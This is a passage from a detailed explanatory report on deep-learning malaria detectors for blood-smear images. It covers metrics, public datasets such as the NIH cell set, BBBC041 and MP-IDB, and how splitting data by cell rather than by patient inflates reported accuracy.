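# Reported accuracy of deep-learning malaria detectors from blood-smear images, and how the origin of the images changes it

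## Blood smears, image classifiers and the measures they are scored by

Malaria is a blood disease caused by single-celled parasites of the genus *Plasmodium*, which *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry from person to person. In its *World malaria report 2025*, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that there were 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. The standard way to confirm an infection is to stain a drop of blood and search it for parasites under a microscope, which takes time, a good slide and a trained reader. For more than a decade, researchers have been training neural networks to search photographs of these slides instead. *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks as feature extractors toward improved malaria parasite detection* (Rajaraman, Antani and colleagues, 2018) reported 95.9% accuracy on images of single cells, and later papers report 98% or more.

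### Parasites under the microscope

A health worker pricks the patient's finger and makes two smears on the same glass slide. For the thin smear, the worker uses the edge of a second slide to spread one small drop of blood into a single layer of cells. For the thick smear, the worker joins two or three larger drops into a patch about a centimetre across, in which the red cells lie many layers deep. Water in the stain bursts those red cells and carries off their haemoglobin, leaving white cells, platelets and any parasites on a pale background.

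Microscopists search the thick smear first because each view of it holds far more blood than a view of a thin smear. Under WHO's *Microscopy examination of thick and thin blood films* (2016), a reader must examine at least 100 fields of the thick smear at high magnification before reporting that it shows no parasites. If microscopists find parasites, they identify the species from the thin smear, because only there are the red cells around the parasites still whole. Machine-learning papers often skip the thick smear altogether. In *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis*, Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning (2022) criticise this as contrary to clinical practice. Thin smears are attractive, though, because they can be divided into separate cells, each of which is either parasitized or not.

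Blood smears are usually stained with Giemsa, a mixture of two dyes. According to WHO's training manual *Basic Malaria Microscopy* (2010), eosin turns the parasite's chromatin (the material of its nucleus) red, and methylene blue turns its cytoplasm blue. A young parasite therefore appears as a red dot on a thin blue ring, inside the pinkish-grey disc of the red cell. This ring stage is the early form of the trophozoite, the parasite's growing stage. The reference page *Malaria*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the average width of a *P. falciparum* ring as one fifth of a red cell. A red cell is about 7.5 micrometres across, so the ring is roughly 1.5 micrometres wide.

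As the trophozoite grows, it accumulates a golden-brown to black pigment. It then becomes a schizont, whose chromatin divides repeatedly until the cell bursts and releases new parasites. Some parasites instead become gametocytes, the sexual forms that a mosquito picks up when it feeds.

Four species of malaria parasite live mainly in humans. *P. falciparum* causes most of the severe cases and deaths. It leaves the red cell at its normal size, its rings often have two chromatin dots, and its gametocytes are crescent-shaped. Its schizonts rarely appear in a smear except in severe cases, so images of *P. falciparum* mostly show rings. *P. vivax* enlarges the red cell and speckles it with fine pink dots, and its schizonts circulate in the blood. *P. ovale* looks much like *P. vivax*, while *P. malariae* can form a band across the cell. A fifth species, *P. knowlesi*, spreads to people from macaques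 in South-East Asia. According to CDC, its early rings resemble those of *P. falciparum* and its older forms resemble those of *P. malariae*.

These descriptions all apply to good slides. Giemsa stain needs water at pH 7.2, and a shift of less than one unit either way visibly changes the parasite's colours. Some clinics use Field or JSB stain instead. If a laboratory makes the smear late, rings can shrink into compact blobs. Drug treatment can remove a ring's visible cytoplasm, and Delahunt and colleagues warn that the dark dot left in a thick smear is very similar to a common kind of debris. Beginners also mistake platelets, stain crystals, dust and bacteria for parasites.

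Parasites lie at several depths in a thick smear, so a microscopist continually adjusts the fine focus while reading, but a photograph usually records a single plane. *Assessing Generalization Capabilities of Malaria Diagnostic Models from Thin Blood Smears* (Guillon, Biga and colleagues, 2024) lists slide quality, lighting, the objective lens, the smartphone and its camera settings among the things that differ between hospitals. All of these factors alter the image but are unrelated to whether the patient has malaria.

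### What the networks do with a picture

A computer stores a colour photograph of one cell as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network that Rajaraman and colleagues built takes an image of 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers. Its first layer slides 32 small filters, each 3 × 3 pixels, across the image. Each filter multiplies the patch beneath it by a set of weights and adds up the results, so the output is large where the patch matches a certain pattern, such as an edge or a change from red to blue. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which shrinks the map and makes the exact position of the pattern matter less. Two more rounds of filtering and pooling combine simple patterns into more complex ones. The last layers produce two scores that add up to 1, one for "parasitized" and one for "uninfected". Networks with this design are called convolutional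 neural networks.

Training sets the filters automatically. Over thousands of images, the program compares the network's score for each image with an expert's label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The filters can end up detecting anything that separates the two classes of images, whether that is the intended feature, such as chromatin dots, or a tint peculiar to one batch of slides. The 95.9% came from larger networks that other groups had already trained on everyday photographs; Rajaraman and colleagues kept those filters and trained only new final layers on blood cells.

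A classifier of this kind needs a person or program to cut out the cells first. Rajaraman and colleagues used a separate program, which found 96.2% of the cells, and removed white blood cells using the expert's annotations, which a clinic does not have. The cut-out cells form the NIH cell dataset, which much of the later literature uses. It contains 27,558 images from Chittagong in Bangladesh, half of them of parasitized cells.

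An object detector takes a whole microscope view, typically 200 to 400 red cells in a thin smear, without needing each cell cut out first. It returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers then compare these boxes with ones drawn by an expert, as *Assessment of Expert-Level Automated Detection of Plasmodium falciparum* did. An unmatched expert box counts as a missed parasite, and an unmatched detector box counts as a false alarm.

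There is no natural count of the places where a detector correctly drew no box. Guillon and colleagues trained one detector, a version of YOLO, to find parasitized cells, and then a second to find every red cell, only to count the uninfected ones.

### Counting right and wrong calls

Every measure in this field is based on comparing the model's results with a reference standard, the method that the researchers treat as the truth. The standard is usually an expert's reading and sometimes a PCR test for parasite DNA. A true positive (TP) is a parasitized cell that the model calls parasitized, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A true negative (TN) is an uninfected cell that the model calls uninfected, and a false positive (FP) is one that it calls parasitized. The model calls a cell parasitized when its score is above a decision threshold, which Guillon and colleagues set at 0.5.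 Lowering the threshold detects more parasitized cells but also produces more false positives.

One result from the same paper makes a good worked example. The team trained its detectors on the NIH field images (whole microscope views from the Chittagong project) and ran them on thin smears from a hospital in another country. Accuracy per cell was 97.89%. Sensitivity was 38.81% and specificity 99.65%, and together these three figures imply that about 2.9% of the cells were parasitized. Scaled to 10,000 cells, the result looks like this:

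| | Model: parasitized | Model: uninfected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly parasitized | 113 (TP) | 177 (FN) | 290 |
| Truly uninfected | 34 (FP) | 9,676 (TN) | 9,710 |

The usual measures follow from those four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 39% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 99.65% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 97.9% |
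| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 77% |
| F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 52% |

So the detector missed about three parasitized cells in five and still had an accuracy of nearly 98%. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, set out the identity behind this:

accuracy = sensitivity × share positive + specificity × (1 − share positive)

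Accuracy here is 0.388 × 0.029 + 0.9965 × 0.971 = 0.979, with sensitivity weighted at 3% and specificity at 97%. A program that called every cell uninfected would have been 97.1% accurate on the same slides.

By the same identity, the detector would have had an accuracy of 69% if half of the cells had been parasitized and its sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. Half of the cells in the NIH cell dataset are parasitized, so accuracy there is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, and a score of 97% means that neither can be below 94%. The high scores on that dataset are therefore not a result of parasitized cells being rare, but they were measured on a mixture of cells that no patient has.

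Precision is even more sensitive to the mixture. Delahunt and colleagues consider a model with a precision of 0.99 on blood with 10,000 parasites per microlitre, which corresponds to about 100 false positives per microlitre. The model produces the same number of false positives when there are fewer parasites. At 100 parasites per microlitre, which they treat as the detection limit a clinic needs, precision therefore falls to 0.5, and F1 falls too.

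The remaining common measure avoids choosing a threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and the area under the curve (AUC) sums it up in one number:

AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative

An area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Most of the curve, however, covers false-alarm rates too high for any laboratory to accept. Blood has about 5 million red cells per microlitre, so at 100 parasites per microlitre there are about 50,000 uninfected cells for every parasitized one. Delahunt and colleagues point out that, at this ratio, a classifier with an AUC of 0.999 can still produce 50 false alarms for each parasite.

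### Cells, images, patients and places

The formulas work for any unit, and papers report correct calls at the level of cells, images (microscope views) or patients. Combining the calls at one level into a call at the next requires a rule. Guillon and colleagues call an image positive if the detector flags at least one cell in it. Diagnosing a patient requires a further rule that combines the images.

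Specificity can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per cell or per image. On held-out images from Chittagong, the same detectors had a cell-level specificity of 99.77%. If false alarms fell at random, an uninfected image of 300 cells would have about a 50% chance of having none (0.9977 to the power of 300 is 0.50). The image-level specificity was 90%, which suggests that the false alarms are concentrated in a few images.

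Because parasite counts differ widely between patients, an algorithm can find most parasites and still miss most infected patients. Delahunt and colleagues imagine four infected people, one with 50,000 parasites per microlitre and three with 300 each. An algorithm that finds every parasite in the first person and none in the others has a sensitivity of 98% per parasite but 25% per patient. They call the scenario realistic, given how much slides vary.

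Developers usually divide one collection of images, train the network on the larger part and test it on the rest. These held-out images are new to the network, but they share a laboratory, a stain and a camera with the training images, and quite possibly patients. An external test uses images from a place, device or period that supplied none of the training images. Faratisha, Yunita and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Malaria Diagnostic*, also count tests on different populations and dataset sources as external, and warn that models with high internal scores often do worse on outside data. Images from a second phone in the same hospital are a much easier external test than images from another country with a different mix of species.

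Suppose a paper reports 97% accuracy on single cells from Chittagong, and a clinic elsewhere is about to fit a phone to its microscope to run the detector. The clinic needs to know how many infected patients the detector would miss and how many healthy patients would be given malaria drugs because of a false positive. How much can the clinic infer about either number from the 97%?

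## Where the public image collections come from

What a clinic can infer from the 97% figure depends first on whose blood is in the images. The NIH cell dataset uses blood from 200 people at one hospital in Bangladesh, 150 of them infected with *P. falciparum* and 50 healthy.

### From 200 people to 27,558 cells

The National Library of Medicine (NLM), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), collected the dataset while developing Malaria Screener, an app that runs on an Android phone fixed to an ordinary light microscope. The images are photographs of Giemsa-stained thin smears taken at Chittagong Medical College Hospital, each showing one microscope view. An expert slide reader at the Mahidol-Oxford Tropical Medicine Research Unit in Bangkok then marked the infected and uninfected cells by hand. NLM mentions no second reader, so any mistakes the expert made went directly into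 the labels.

Rajaraman and colleagues used software to cut out the cells. A filter that responds to round blobs first put a marker near the centre of each red cell. The program then fitted a closed curve around each marker and moved it until it lay along the cell's edge. A clean-up step used the average cell size to delete specks of stain and other false detections. The team checked every region against the expert's marks. A region with exactly one mark counted as correct, a region with none as a false alarm, and a region with several as a clump that the program had failed to divide. The program produced roughly one false alarm for every 17 correct regions.

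The resulting images are small and vary in size, and each shows one cell on a nearly black background (Al Kafi, Hussain and colleagues, 2026, *EMFE*). Some uninfected cells have stain artefacts or impurities, which make them harder to tell from parasitized ones.

The dataset has 13,779 images in each class. Uninfected cells far outnumber infected ones in blood smears, so the makers must have left out most of their uninfected cells, but the paper's methods section does not describe how they chose which to keep. If they favoured clean, well-separated cells, specificity on this dataset will be higher than it would be on a whole slide.

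### Which patient a cell came from

A typical file name is `C33P1thinF_IMG_20150619_114756a_cell_179.png`. NLM explains that "P1" is the patient code. The middle part looks like a phone camera's date and time stamp, with the date 19 June 2015, and the last number identifies the cell.

The P number alone does not reliably identify the patient, however. NLM's patient list uses longer codes such as `C47P8thinOriginal`, and a public listing of the files credited to Jaeger, Yu and colleagues includes an uninfected cell called `C1_thinF_IMG_20150604_104722_cell_9.png`, which has no P number. A script that searches only for a "P" would find no patient for that file.

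NLM also publishes two lists that link patients to cells, one per class. The list for parasitized cells has 151 entries for 150 people, because the slide images of one patient (C47P8) come from two microscope models. Treating each entry as a separate person could therefore put that patient's cells in both the training and test sets. The list for uninfected cells has 201 entries: the same 151, plus one for each of the 50 healthy people.

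The 50 healthy people supplied only uninfected cells. Al Kafi and colleagues confirmed from the lists that all 150 infected patients appear in both classes, and found that the patient code in the file name matched the lists for all 27,558 images. Kunwar and Dangol (2026) wrongly state in *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* that all 200 slides contain both classes, although the healthy people have no parasitized cells. This error does not undermine their split, which they made by file-name prefix.

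The number of healthy people (50) matters because a network can learn the tint of a healthy person's slide from some of its cells, then label the slide's other cells correctly without detecting anything about parasites.

The version of the dataset that TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, offers for download omits the patient codes. It is a single block of 27,558 examples, each with only an image and a label, and it has no ready-made test set. The obvious way for a user to create one is therefore to divide the cells at random.

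### Whole views from the same hospital

Papers also use the name "NIH dataset" for a different collection, the NIH field images. These are 965 photographs of whole microscope views, five from each of 193 people in Chittagong (148 infected and 45 uninfected). Each photograph measures 5,312 × 2,988 pixels and shows about 200 red cells.

Wilm, Rivera Monroy and colleagues (2025) counted the labels in *A COCO-Formatted Instance-Level Dataset*. The cells have full outlines in 165 images, from 33 people, but only a dot at the centre in the other 800, which makes those images little use for training a detector that must draw boxes. Their counts add up to 7,952 infected and 188,711 uninfected red cells, so about 4% of the red cells are infected, compared with 50% in the cell dataset.

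Wilm and colleagues then converted the dots into bounding boxes. They outlined the cells with Cellpose, a general program for that task, gave each outline the class of the dot inside it, and corrected the results by hand. Cellpose also found 19,592 cells that the original reader had not marked, many of them cut off by the edge of the view. The team labelled these "ambiguous" and recommends leaving them out of any scoring. The boxes are among the more useful releases of 2025, but they include no new blood samples.

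The National Library of Medicine's datasheet, *Malaria Data*, lists labels for the field images that the cell dataset lacks, including platelets, bacteria, debris, air bubbles, dead parasites and parasites outside cells. A detector used in a clinic has to handle all of these.

The same datasheet lists the 27,558 single-cell images under the entry for the 193 people. The single-cell and field-image sets probably share most of their patients, although NLM does not say which ones. Testing a model on the field images after training it on the single cells is therefore not an external test.

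One copy of the cell dataset may already include cells from the NIH field images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes 27,560 training images and a further 15,832 test images, and credits them all to Rajaraman and colleagues, whose set has only 27,558 images. Of the test images, 7,952 show infected cells, which is exactly the number of infected cells in the NIH field images, so the extra images may well have been cropped from them. In that case the test set would share many patients with the training set, and perhaps some cells.

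### Thick smears and natural proportions

The cell dataset has no thick smears, but NLM has published these separately. *Deep Learning for Smartphone-Based Malaria Parasite Detection in Thick Blood Smears* (Yang, Poostchi and colleagues, 2020) describes 1,819 phone photographs from 150 *P. falciparum* patients in Chittagong, with 84,961 marked parasites. Each patient has between 8 and 3,130 marked parasites, the kind of unevenness Delahunt and colleagues warn about. The download page, *Malaria Thick Blood Smears*, lists a separate folder for each patient, which makes it easy to keep patients apart when splitting the data.

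NLM later added thick smears from 150 patients with *P. vivax* and 50 uninfected people. *Deep learning-based malaria parasite detection* reports a total of 5,941 images from all 350 people.

A second NLM collection, from Sudan, is closer to what clinic staff would see. According to its datasheet, *NLM Malaria Screener*, it covers 95 patients from each of two hospitals, with one slide per patient containing both a thick and a thin smear. Of the 190 patients, 61 had *P. falciparum*, 38 had *P. vivax*, one had both and 90 had neither.

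The thin smears contain 395 infected cells among 220,686 red cells, or 0.18%. Among infected patients alone, the share is about 0.35%, less than a tenth of the share in the NIH field images. Some thin-smear images from infected patients show no infected cells, because the microscopists diagnosed these patients from the thick smear.

The Sudan set has two drawbacks for developers. Its labels are only counts per image, so they do not show where a parasite is. The images from one hospital are all landscape and those from the other are all portrait, and 28 of the 38 *P. vivax* patients came from the hospital with landscape images. A network that receives whole images could use their orientation to predict the species.

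### Other species

The best-known public set of *P. vivax* images is BBBC041. The Broad Institute's *P. vivax (malaria) infected human blood smears* describes 1,364 images with about 80,000 cells, in three parts, each prepared by a different researcher. One part comes from Brazil, one from "Southeast Asia", and the third is a "time course" with no place given. The page does not specify any Southeast Asian country, the microscope, the camera or the number of patients.

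Each cell in BBBC041 has a bounding box and a class. Two classes are for uninfected cells (red and white), and four are for the stages of the parasite. Annotators could also mark a cell as "difficult". Stefanie Lopes, a malaria researcher in Brazil, classified the infected cells in all three parts, so the stage labels at least reflect one person's judgement.

Igwezeke, Ugwuishiwu and colleagues (2026), in *MORPHA*, found 1,328 images in BBBC041, not 1,364, and counted the cells of each class in the 1,208 training images. Excluding the difficult cells, 2,149 of 79,672 cells (2.7%) are infected. Of these, 1,473 are trophozoites and 353 are rings, whereas images of *P. falciparum* mostly show rings. *MalariAI* (2026) wrongly describes BBBC041 as an NIH set of *P. falciparum* smears. A reader who believed this would mistake a test on a different species for one on the same species.

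NLM also has thin smears from 171 *P. vivax* patients in Bangkok, but its datasheet still gives "TBD" in place of a download link.

Researchers mostly have to rely on *MP-IDB* for images of *P. ovale* and *P. malariae*. *MP-IDB* (Loddo, Di Ruberto and colleagues, 2019) contains 229 images of Giemsa-stained thin smears, all taken at the university hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland, with the same Leica microscope and its built-in camera. The images show about 48,000 blood cells and 840 parasites. Every image has at least one parasite, so the set cannot be used to test whether a detector wrongly reports parasites in healthy blood.

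The collection has 229 images, of which 122 show *P. falciparum*, 41 *P. vivax*, 37 *P. malariae* and 29 *P. ovale*. The paper's text gives 46 images of *P. vivax*, but its table gives 41, and only 41 is consistent with the total.

The parasites are even less evenly spread than the images. *P. falciparum* rings make up 695 of the 840 parasites, while the set has just one each of *P. ovale* schizonts, *P. vivax* schizonts and *P. malariae* rings. A score for any of those three would be based on a single parasite. The file names follow the pattern `ImXXXPR.png`, where P is a letter for the species and R is a letter for the stage. They contain no patient code, and the paper does not give the number of patients.

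### Other microscopes and stains

Sultani, Nawaz and colleagues built the M5 collection to isolate the effect of the microscope (*Towards Low-Cost and Efficient Malaria Detection*, 2021). The team, based in Pakistan, photographed the same 1,257 regions of *P. vivax* thin smears through an Olympus that costs about $3,000 and a microscope that costs about $160. They used both microscopes at magnifications of 100, 400 and 1,000 times, which gave six images of each region and 7,542 in all.

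Doctors were reluctant to label pictures from the cheap microscope. A haematologist with more than 20 years' experience therefore searched the slides only under the Olympus, at 1,000× magnification, pointing out each infected cell and naming its stage. Extra phone cameras recorded the slide's position so that the team could find the same spot again. Software then copied the boxes marking these cells to the other five pictures of the same spot by matching details between the pictures, and people checked each image and corrected the boxes. A blurred cell in a picture from the cheap microscope can therefore have a label that no expert could have given confidently from that picture alone.

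The paper's total of 20,331 infected cells counts each cell once for every picture in which it appears, and there are only 3,624 different cells. The slides come from "several" patients, but the paper does not give the number.

Most public image sets use Giemsa stain alone. *Dataset B* (Delgado-Ortet, Molina and colleagues, 2020) is an exception. It contains 331 images, all from five patients, from a Barcelona hospital that uses May Grünwald-Giemsa, a related mixture. *Malaria-Detection-2019* (Abbas and Dijkstra, 2019) contains 883 Giemsa-stained images of *P. falciparum* from 17 patients, with a stage label for each parasite.

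### Images from Africa, and the newest sets

WHO's African region had about 95% of the world's malaria cases in 2024, according to figures cited by Kunwar and Dangol. Isewon, Adegoke and colleagues (2025), in *An interactive mindmap of blood film images for automated malaria diagnosis*, reviewed papers from 2014 to 2024 and found 71 image datasets, only 12 of which came from Africa. Of the 71, 44 contained only thin smears and 13 only thick smears.

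Igwezeke and colleagues describe the Lacuna images from Uganda as 2,747 whole microscope views, mostly of thick smears, taken with a phone held over the eyepiece. Boxes mark the objects in two classes. They do not give the number of patients or the parasite species. For *Blood smear imagery dataset for malaria parasite detection*, Lufyagila, Mgawe and Sam (2024) collected images at five health centres in Tanzania's Tanga region with a 4K camera mounted on the microscope.

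Two sets described in 2026 are larger, but it is unclear whether other researchers can download them. *Detection of malaria infection from parasite-free blood smears* (2026) uses phone photographs from Benin, with ten views from each of 316 people without fever. Microscopists had found no parasites on any of these slides, but a PCR test showed which people were infected. The images therefore cannot be used to train a network to find visible parasites.

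The other set comes from India's National Institute of Malaria Research. *A hybrid machine learning approach for automated malaria diagnosis from thin blood smear images* (2026) describes 15,938 images, 9,221 of them infected, taken with a phone held to the microscope. The set has no patient records, and according to the paper, several images may come from the same person.

### The collections side by side

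In the table, "not reported" means the makers' own description of the set leaves the item out, and "not given" means the account used in this report leaves it out. The smears in all the sets are Giemsa-stained, except those in the Barcelona set and possibly the Uganda set.

| Collection | Country | Species | Smear | Device | Patients | Images | Type of label | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
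| NIH cell dataset | Bangladesh | *P. falciparum* | Thin | Phone on microscope | 200 (150 infected) | 27,558 single cells | Class of each cell | 50% of cells parasitized |
| NIH field images | Bangladesh | *P. falciparum* | Thin | Phone on microscope | 193 (148 infected) | 965 | Outlines or dots; boxes since 2025 | 4% of red cells infected |
| NLM thick smears | Bangladesh | *P. falciparum*, *P. vivax* | Thick | Phone on microscope | 350 (300 infected) | 5,941 | Marked parasites and white cells | 86% of patients infected |
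| NLM Sudan | Sudan | *P. falciparum*, *P. vivax* | Both | Phone on microscope | 190 (100 infected) | 2,944 thick, 875 thin | Counts per image | 0.18% of red cells infected |
| BBBC041 | Brazil, "Southeast Asia" | *P. vivax* | Thin | **Not reported** | **Not reported** | 1,364 | Box and class of each cell | 2.7% of cells infected |
| MP-IDB | Switzerland | Four species | Thin | Leica microscope with camera | **Not reported** | 229 | Position, species and stage of parasites | About 1.8% of cells; no parasite-free images |
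| M5 | Pakistan (makers' base) | *P. vivax* | Thin | Phone on a costly and a cheap microscope | **"Several"** | 7,542 of 1,257 regions | Box and stage of infected cells | Uninfected cells not labelled |
| Lacuna | Uganda | Not given | Mostly thick | Phone over eyepiece | **Not given** | 2,747 | Boxes in two classes | Not given |
| Abbas and Dijkstra | Not given | *P. falciparum* | Thin | Not given | 17 (all infected) | 883 | Position and stage of parasites | Infected patients only |
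| Delgado-Ortet and colleagues | Spain | Not given | Not given | Olympus microscope with camera | 5 (all infected) | 331 | Not given | Infected patients only |

The most serious omission is the number of patients. Images from one slide share the same stain and blood, so 229 images from 100 people would be much stronger evidence than 229 images from ten. Nobody outside Lausanne can tell which is closer to the truth for MP-IDB. Without patient codes, users can only divide a dataset by image. *MalariAI* split the BBBC041 training images this way, into sets of 966 and 242, with no way to know whether both sets included the same person's blood.

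## Scores from a single collection: splitting by cell and splitting by patient

The NIH cell dataset includes patient codes, so researchers can split it randomly by cell or separate it by patient. Most split it randomly by cell. Published accuracies on the dataset range from about 94% to just over 99%, and the choice of split accounts for only part of that range.

### Published scores and the splits behind them

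*MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) lists six earlier results on the dataset. The lowest, 95.0%, is from a 2022 vision transformer, a network that compares patches of an image with one another. The highest, 99.2%, is from a 2020 smartphone system. The only one from 2025, a network called UltraLightSqueezeNet with about 120,000 adjustable weights, scored 96.6%.

Hou and colleagues say all six results come from random cell splits. That is probably wrong for the oldest result, 95.9% from 2018, because Rajaraman and colleagues reported the same figure that year using a split by patient.

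Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues (August 2026), in *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*, randomly assigned 70% of the images to training, 15% to choosing settings and 15% to the test. Their most accurate network, a small one with four convolutional layers, scored 95.26%. They also lowered the decision threshold of a deeper network from 0.5 to 0.05. It then missed 61 of the 2,067 parasitized test cells instead of 177, but its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 94.3% because it raised more false alarms. A network with accuracy near the bottom of the published range can therefore find more parasitized cells than networks that score higher.

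Dehbi and colleagues rightly warn that their scores may be optimistic, since cells from one patient can fall on both sides of the split. They say they did not fix this because the public release has no patient identifiers, but the National Library of Medicine provides the patient lists in the same entry as the images. Two of the papers they cite split the same cells by patient. Dehbi and colleagues may have used a copy without the patient codes, such as TensorFlow's.

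Their 95.26% is also lower than the 95.9% from 2018, although a random split should make the test easier. Differences in network and training can outweigh the effect of the split, so readers can't tell from an accuracy figure alone which kind of split was used. Scores on relabelled versions of the dataset are even harder to compare because the correct answers have changed too.

### How a random cell split leaks information

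The dataset has about 138 cells per person on average. If 70% of the cells are randomly assigned to the training set, a typical test cell has around 96 cells from the same person in the training set. Even a person who supplied only ten cells would have about a six-in-a-million chance of having none in the training set. In practice, the network is therefore trained on cells from everyone in the test set.

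How the images are split matters because cells from one slide look alike in ways that have nothing to do with malaria. They share a batch of stain and were photographed by phone under similar light and focus. These similarities can help a network classify the cells.

A model can correctly classify cells from the 50 healthy people by the tint of the slide alone. If the uninfected cells came evenly from all 200 people, about 3,400 of them, a quarter of the class, could be classified this way.

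Recognising the slide helps a network classify cells even from the 150 infected patients, though it is not enough on its own because they supplied both infected and uninfected cells. A faint purple dot may be a parasite on a pale slide but a speck of dye on a heavily stained one. A network trained on 96 labelled cells from a slide has seen many examples of parasites and specks in that stain, but it has no labelled examples from a clinic's next patient.

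A patient-separated split puts all of a person's cells in either the training set or the test set, which removes both kinds of help. Accuracy cannot fall very much as a result on this dataset. Most parasites are obvious enough for a network to detect without information about the slide, so the leak can only help with the few cells it would otherwise get wrong. Counting errors is therefore more informative than comparing two accuracies that are both above 95%.

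### ResNet-50 with both splits

Rajaraman and colleagues published the first comparison of the two splits on this dataset in the 2018 paper that introduced it. They used five-fold cross-validation. For the patient split, they divided the people into five groups, each with between 5,399 and 5,592 cells. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, repeating this until every group had served as the test set, so the average does not depend on which patients happened to land in a single test set.

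The team then repeated the evaluation after splitting the cells at random, because the only earlier results available for comparison came from random splits. They reported both sets of results for their best network, ResNet-50, which had learned its filters from everyday photographs.

| ResNet-50 | Random cell split | Patient-separated split |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Sensitivity | 98.1% | 94.7% |
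| Specificity | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| AUC | 0.999 | 0.991 |

The fall of 2.7 points means the network makes about three times as many mistakes on people whose cells it has not trained on. Over the whole dataset, these percentages correspond to about 260 missed parasitized cells and 110 false alarms with the random split, compared with about 730 and 390 with patients kept apart. The AUC also falls, so moving the decision threshold would not repair the loss.

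The split also changes how ResNet-50 compares with earlier networks. The four earlier deep-learning papers in the team's comparison had accuracies between 96.3% and 98.1%, on other and mostly smaller sets of images. ResNet-50's accuracy is above that range when the cells are split at random and below it when they are split by patient.

Rajaraman and colleagues attributed the drop to differences in stain between patients, and suggested training on more stains or adjusting the colours of the images to a common standard. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The error counts also do not show which of the two shortcuts had the larger effect. If the networks mainly recognised healthy people's slides, specificity should fall most when the data are split by patient. False alarms did grow by a larger factor than misses (3.5 against 2.8), but sensitivity fell by more percentage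 points than specificity.

The results also varied between patient groups. ResNet-50's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over the five groups. Xception, another network, averaged 89.0% in the first round of tests with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, and its specificity varied by 21.8 points. With only five groups, so wide a spread almost certainly means that Xception did very badly on at least one. The paper gives no spread for the random split, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 2.7-point gap could be due to chance, but the gap is more than three times ResNet-50's standard deviation across patient groups.

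The paper labels the 95.9% "patient level", but the network classified each of the 27,558 cells and did not diagnose any of the 200 people. In the terms used here, the 95.9% is a cell-level result from a patient-separated split, so it doesn't show how many infected people the network would miss. At a specificity of 97.2%, a thousand cells from a healthy person would produce 28 false alarms on average, and a clinic that treated everyone with at least one flagged cell would treat almost everyone.

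The same slip affects a calculation near the end of the paper. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude from the sensitivity and specificity that 11 red cells "need to be tested to return 10 positive results". That could be true only for cells already known to be parasitized. About 4% of the red cells in the NIH field images are infected, so 11 cells picked at random would usually include none that were infected.

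### The 99.5% ensemble of 2019

A year later, three members of the same laboratory reported a far higher score in *Performance evaluation of deep neural ensembles toward malaria parasite detection* (Rajaraman, Jaeger and Antani, 2019). They again used five-fold cross-validation on the 27,558 cells and again wrote that they had kept patients apart. Their best accuracy was 99.51%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, from an ensemble that averaged the scores of two networks, VGG-19 and SqueezeNet. The error rate was 0.5%, down from 4.1% in the 2018 paper.

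Averaging the networks added only 0.19 points to the 99.32% that VGG-19 reached alone. All four single networks scored between 98.66% and 99.32%, whereas no network had passed 95.9% the year before, when the data were split by patient. The ensemble therefore can't be the main cause of the improvement, although the paper credits it.

Better training is a more promising explanation. In 2018 the team kept the ready-made filters and trained only the final layers, whereas in 2019 they retrained the pre-trained networks from end to end. They also rotated, shifted, sheared, zoomed and flipped the training images at random, which the 2018 paper does not mention. Both changes usually help. But the team's own small network, which had no ready-made filters to retrain, also rose from 94.0% in 2018 to 99.09% in 2019. Its design had changed too, which confounds the comparison. None of the listed alterations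 changes an image's colour, which the team had blamed for the drop in 2018.

Hou and colleagues provide a rough check. They too started from networks trained on everyday photographs and randomly altered the training images, including their colours. With no patient's cells in both the training and test sets, their best network reached 96.75%.

The spread in accuracy across the five groups looks oddest. If each group were a random sample of 5,500 cells, chance alone would make accuracy vary between groups by about 0.3 points at 95.9%, and by about 0.1 points at 99.5%. The actual spread in 2018 was 0.8 points, nearly three times what chance would give, as one would expect if some patients' slides are harder than others. In 2019 it was 0.1 points, so each group produced about 27 mistakes, give or take about five, as though it made no difference which patients were in it.

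A network might really have become that insensitive to the stain, but the same pattern would appear if cells from one patient had accidentally ended up in several groups. Readers cannot check this because the 2019 paper, unlike the 2018 one, does not list how many cells of each class went into each group. Someone could find out which explanation is right by retraining VGG-19 with the public patient lists.

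Choosing the best ensemble probably also raised the score a little. The team compared nine combinations and describes no separate test set, so it seems to have published the same scores it used to pick the winner. Selecting this way favours combinations that scored well by chance, but it could not add three points. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the 99.5% is a poor guide to how well a network does on new patients, even in Chittagong.

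### Eight networks and three draws of patients

*MalariaNet*, which came out in June 2026, reports a wider comparison of the two splits. Hou and colleagues trained eight networks with both kinds of split, three times each. One of the eight, also called MalariaNet, has about 21,000 weights, small enough for a cheap single-chip computer.

They assigned cells to people by the number after the "C" at the start of each file name. This avoids the gaps in the P codes, as only 86.5% of the names contain the combined C and P code. The C numbers give 200 groups, matching the number of people, and the largest group holds 2.5% of the cells. About 140 groups were used for training, 30 for choosing settings and 30 for testing. Each of the three runs used a different random seed, which determines the program's random choices, including which 30 people form the test set.

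In the table, the gap is in percentage points and the ± figure is the standard deviation over the three runs.

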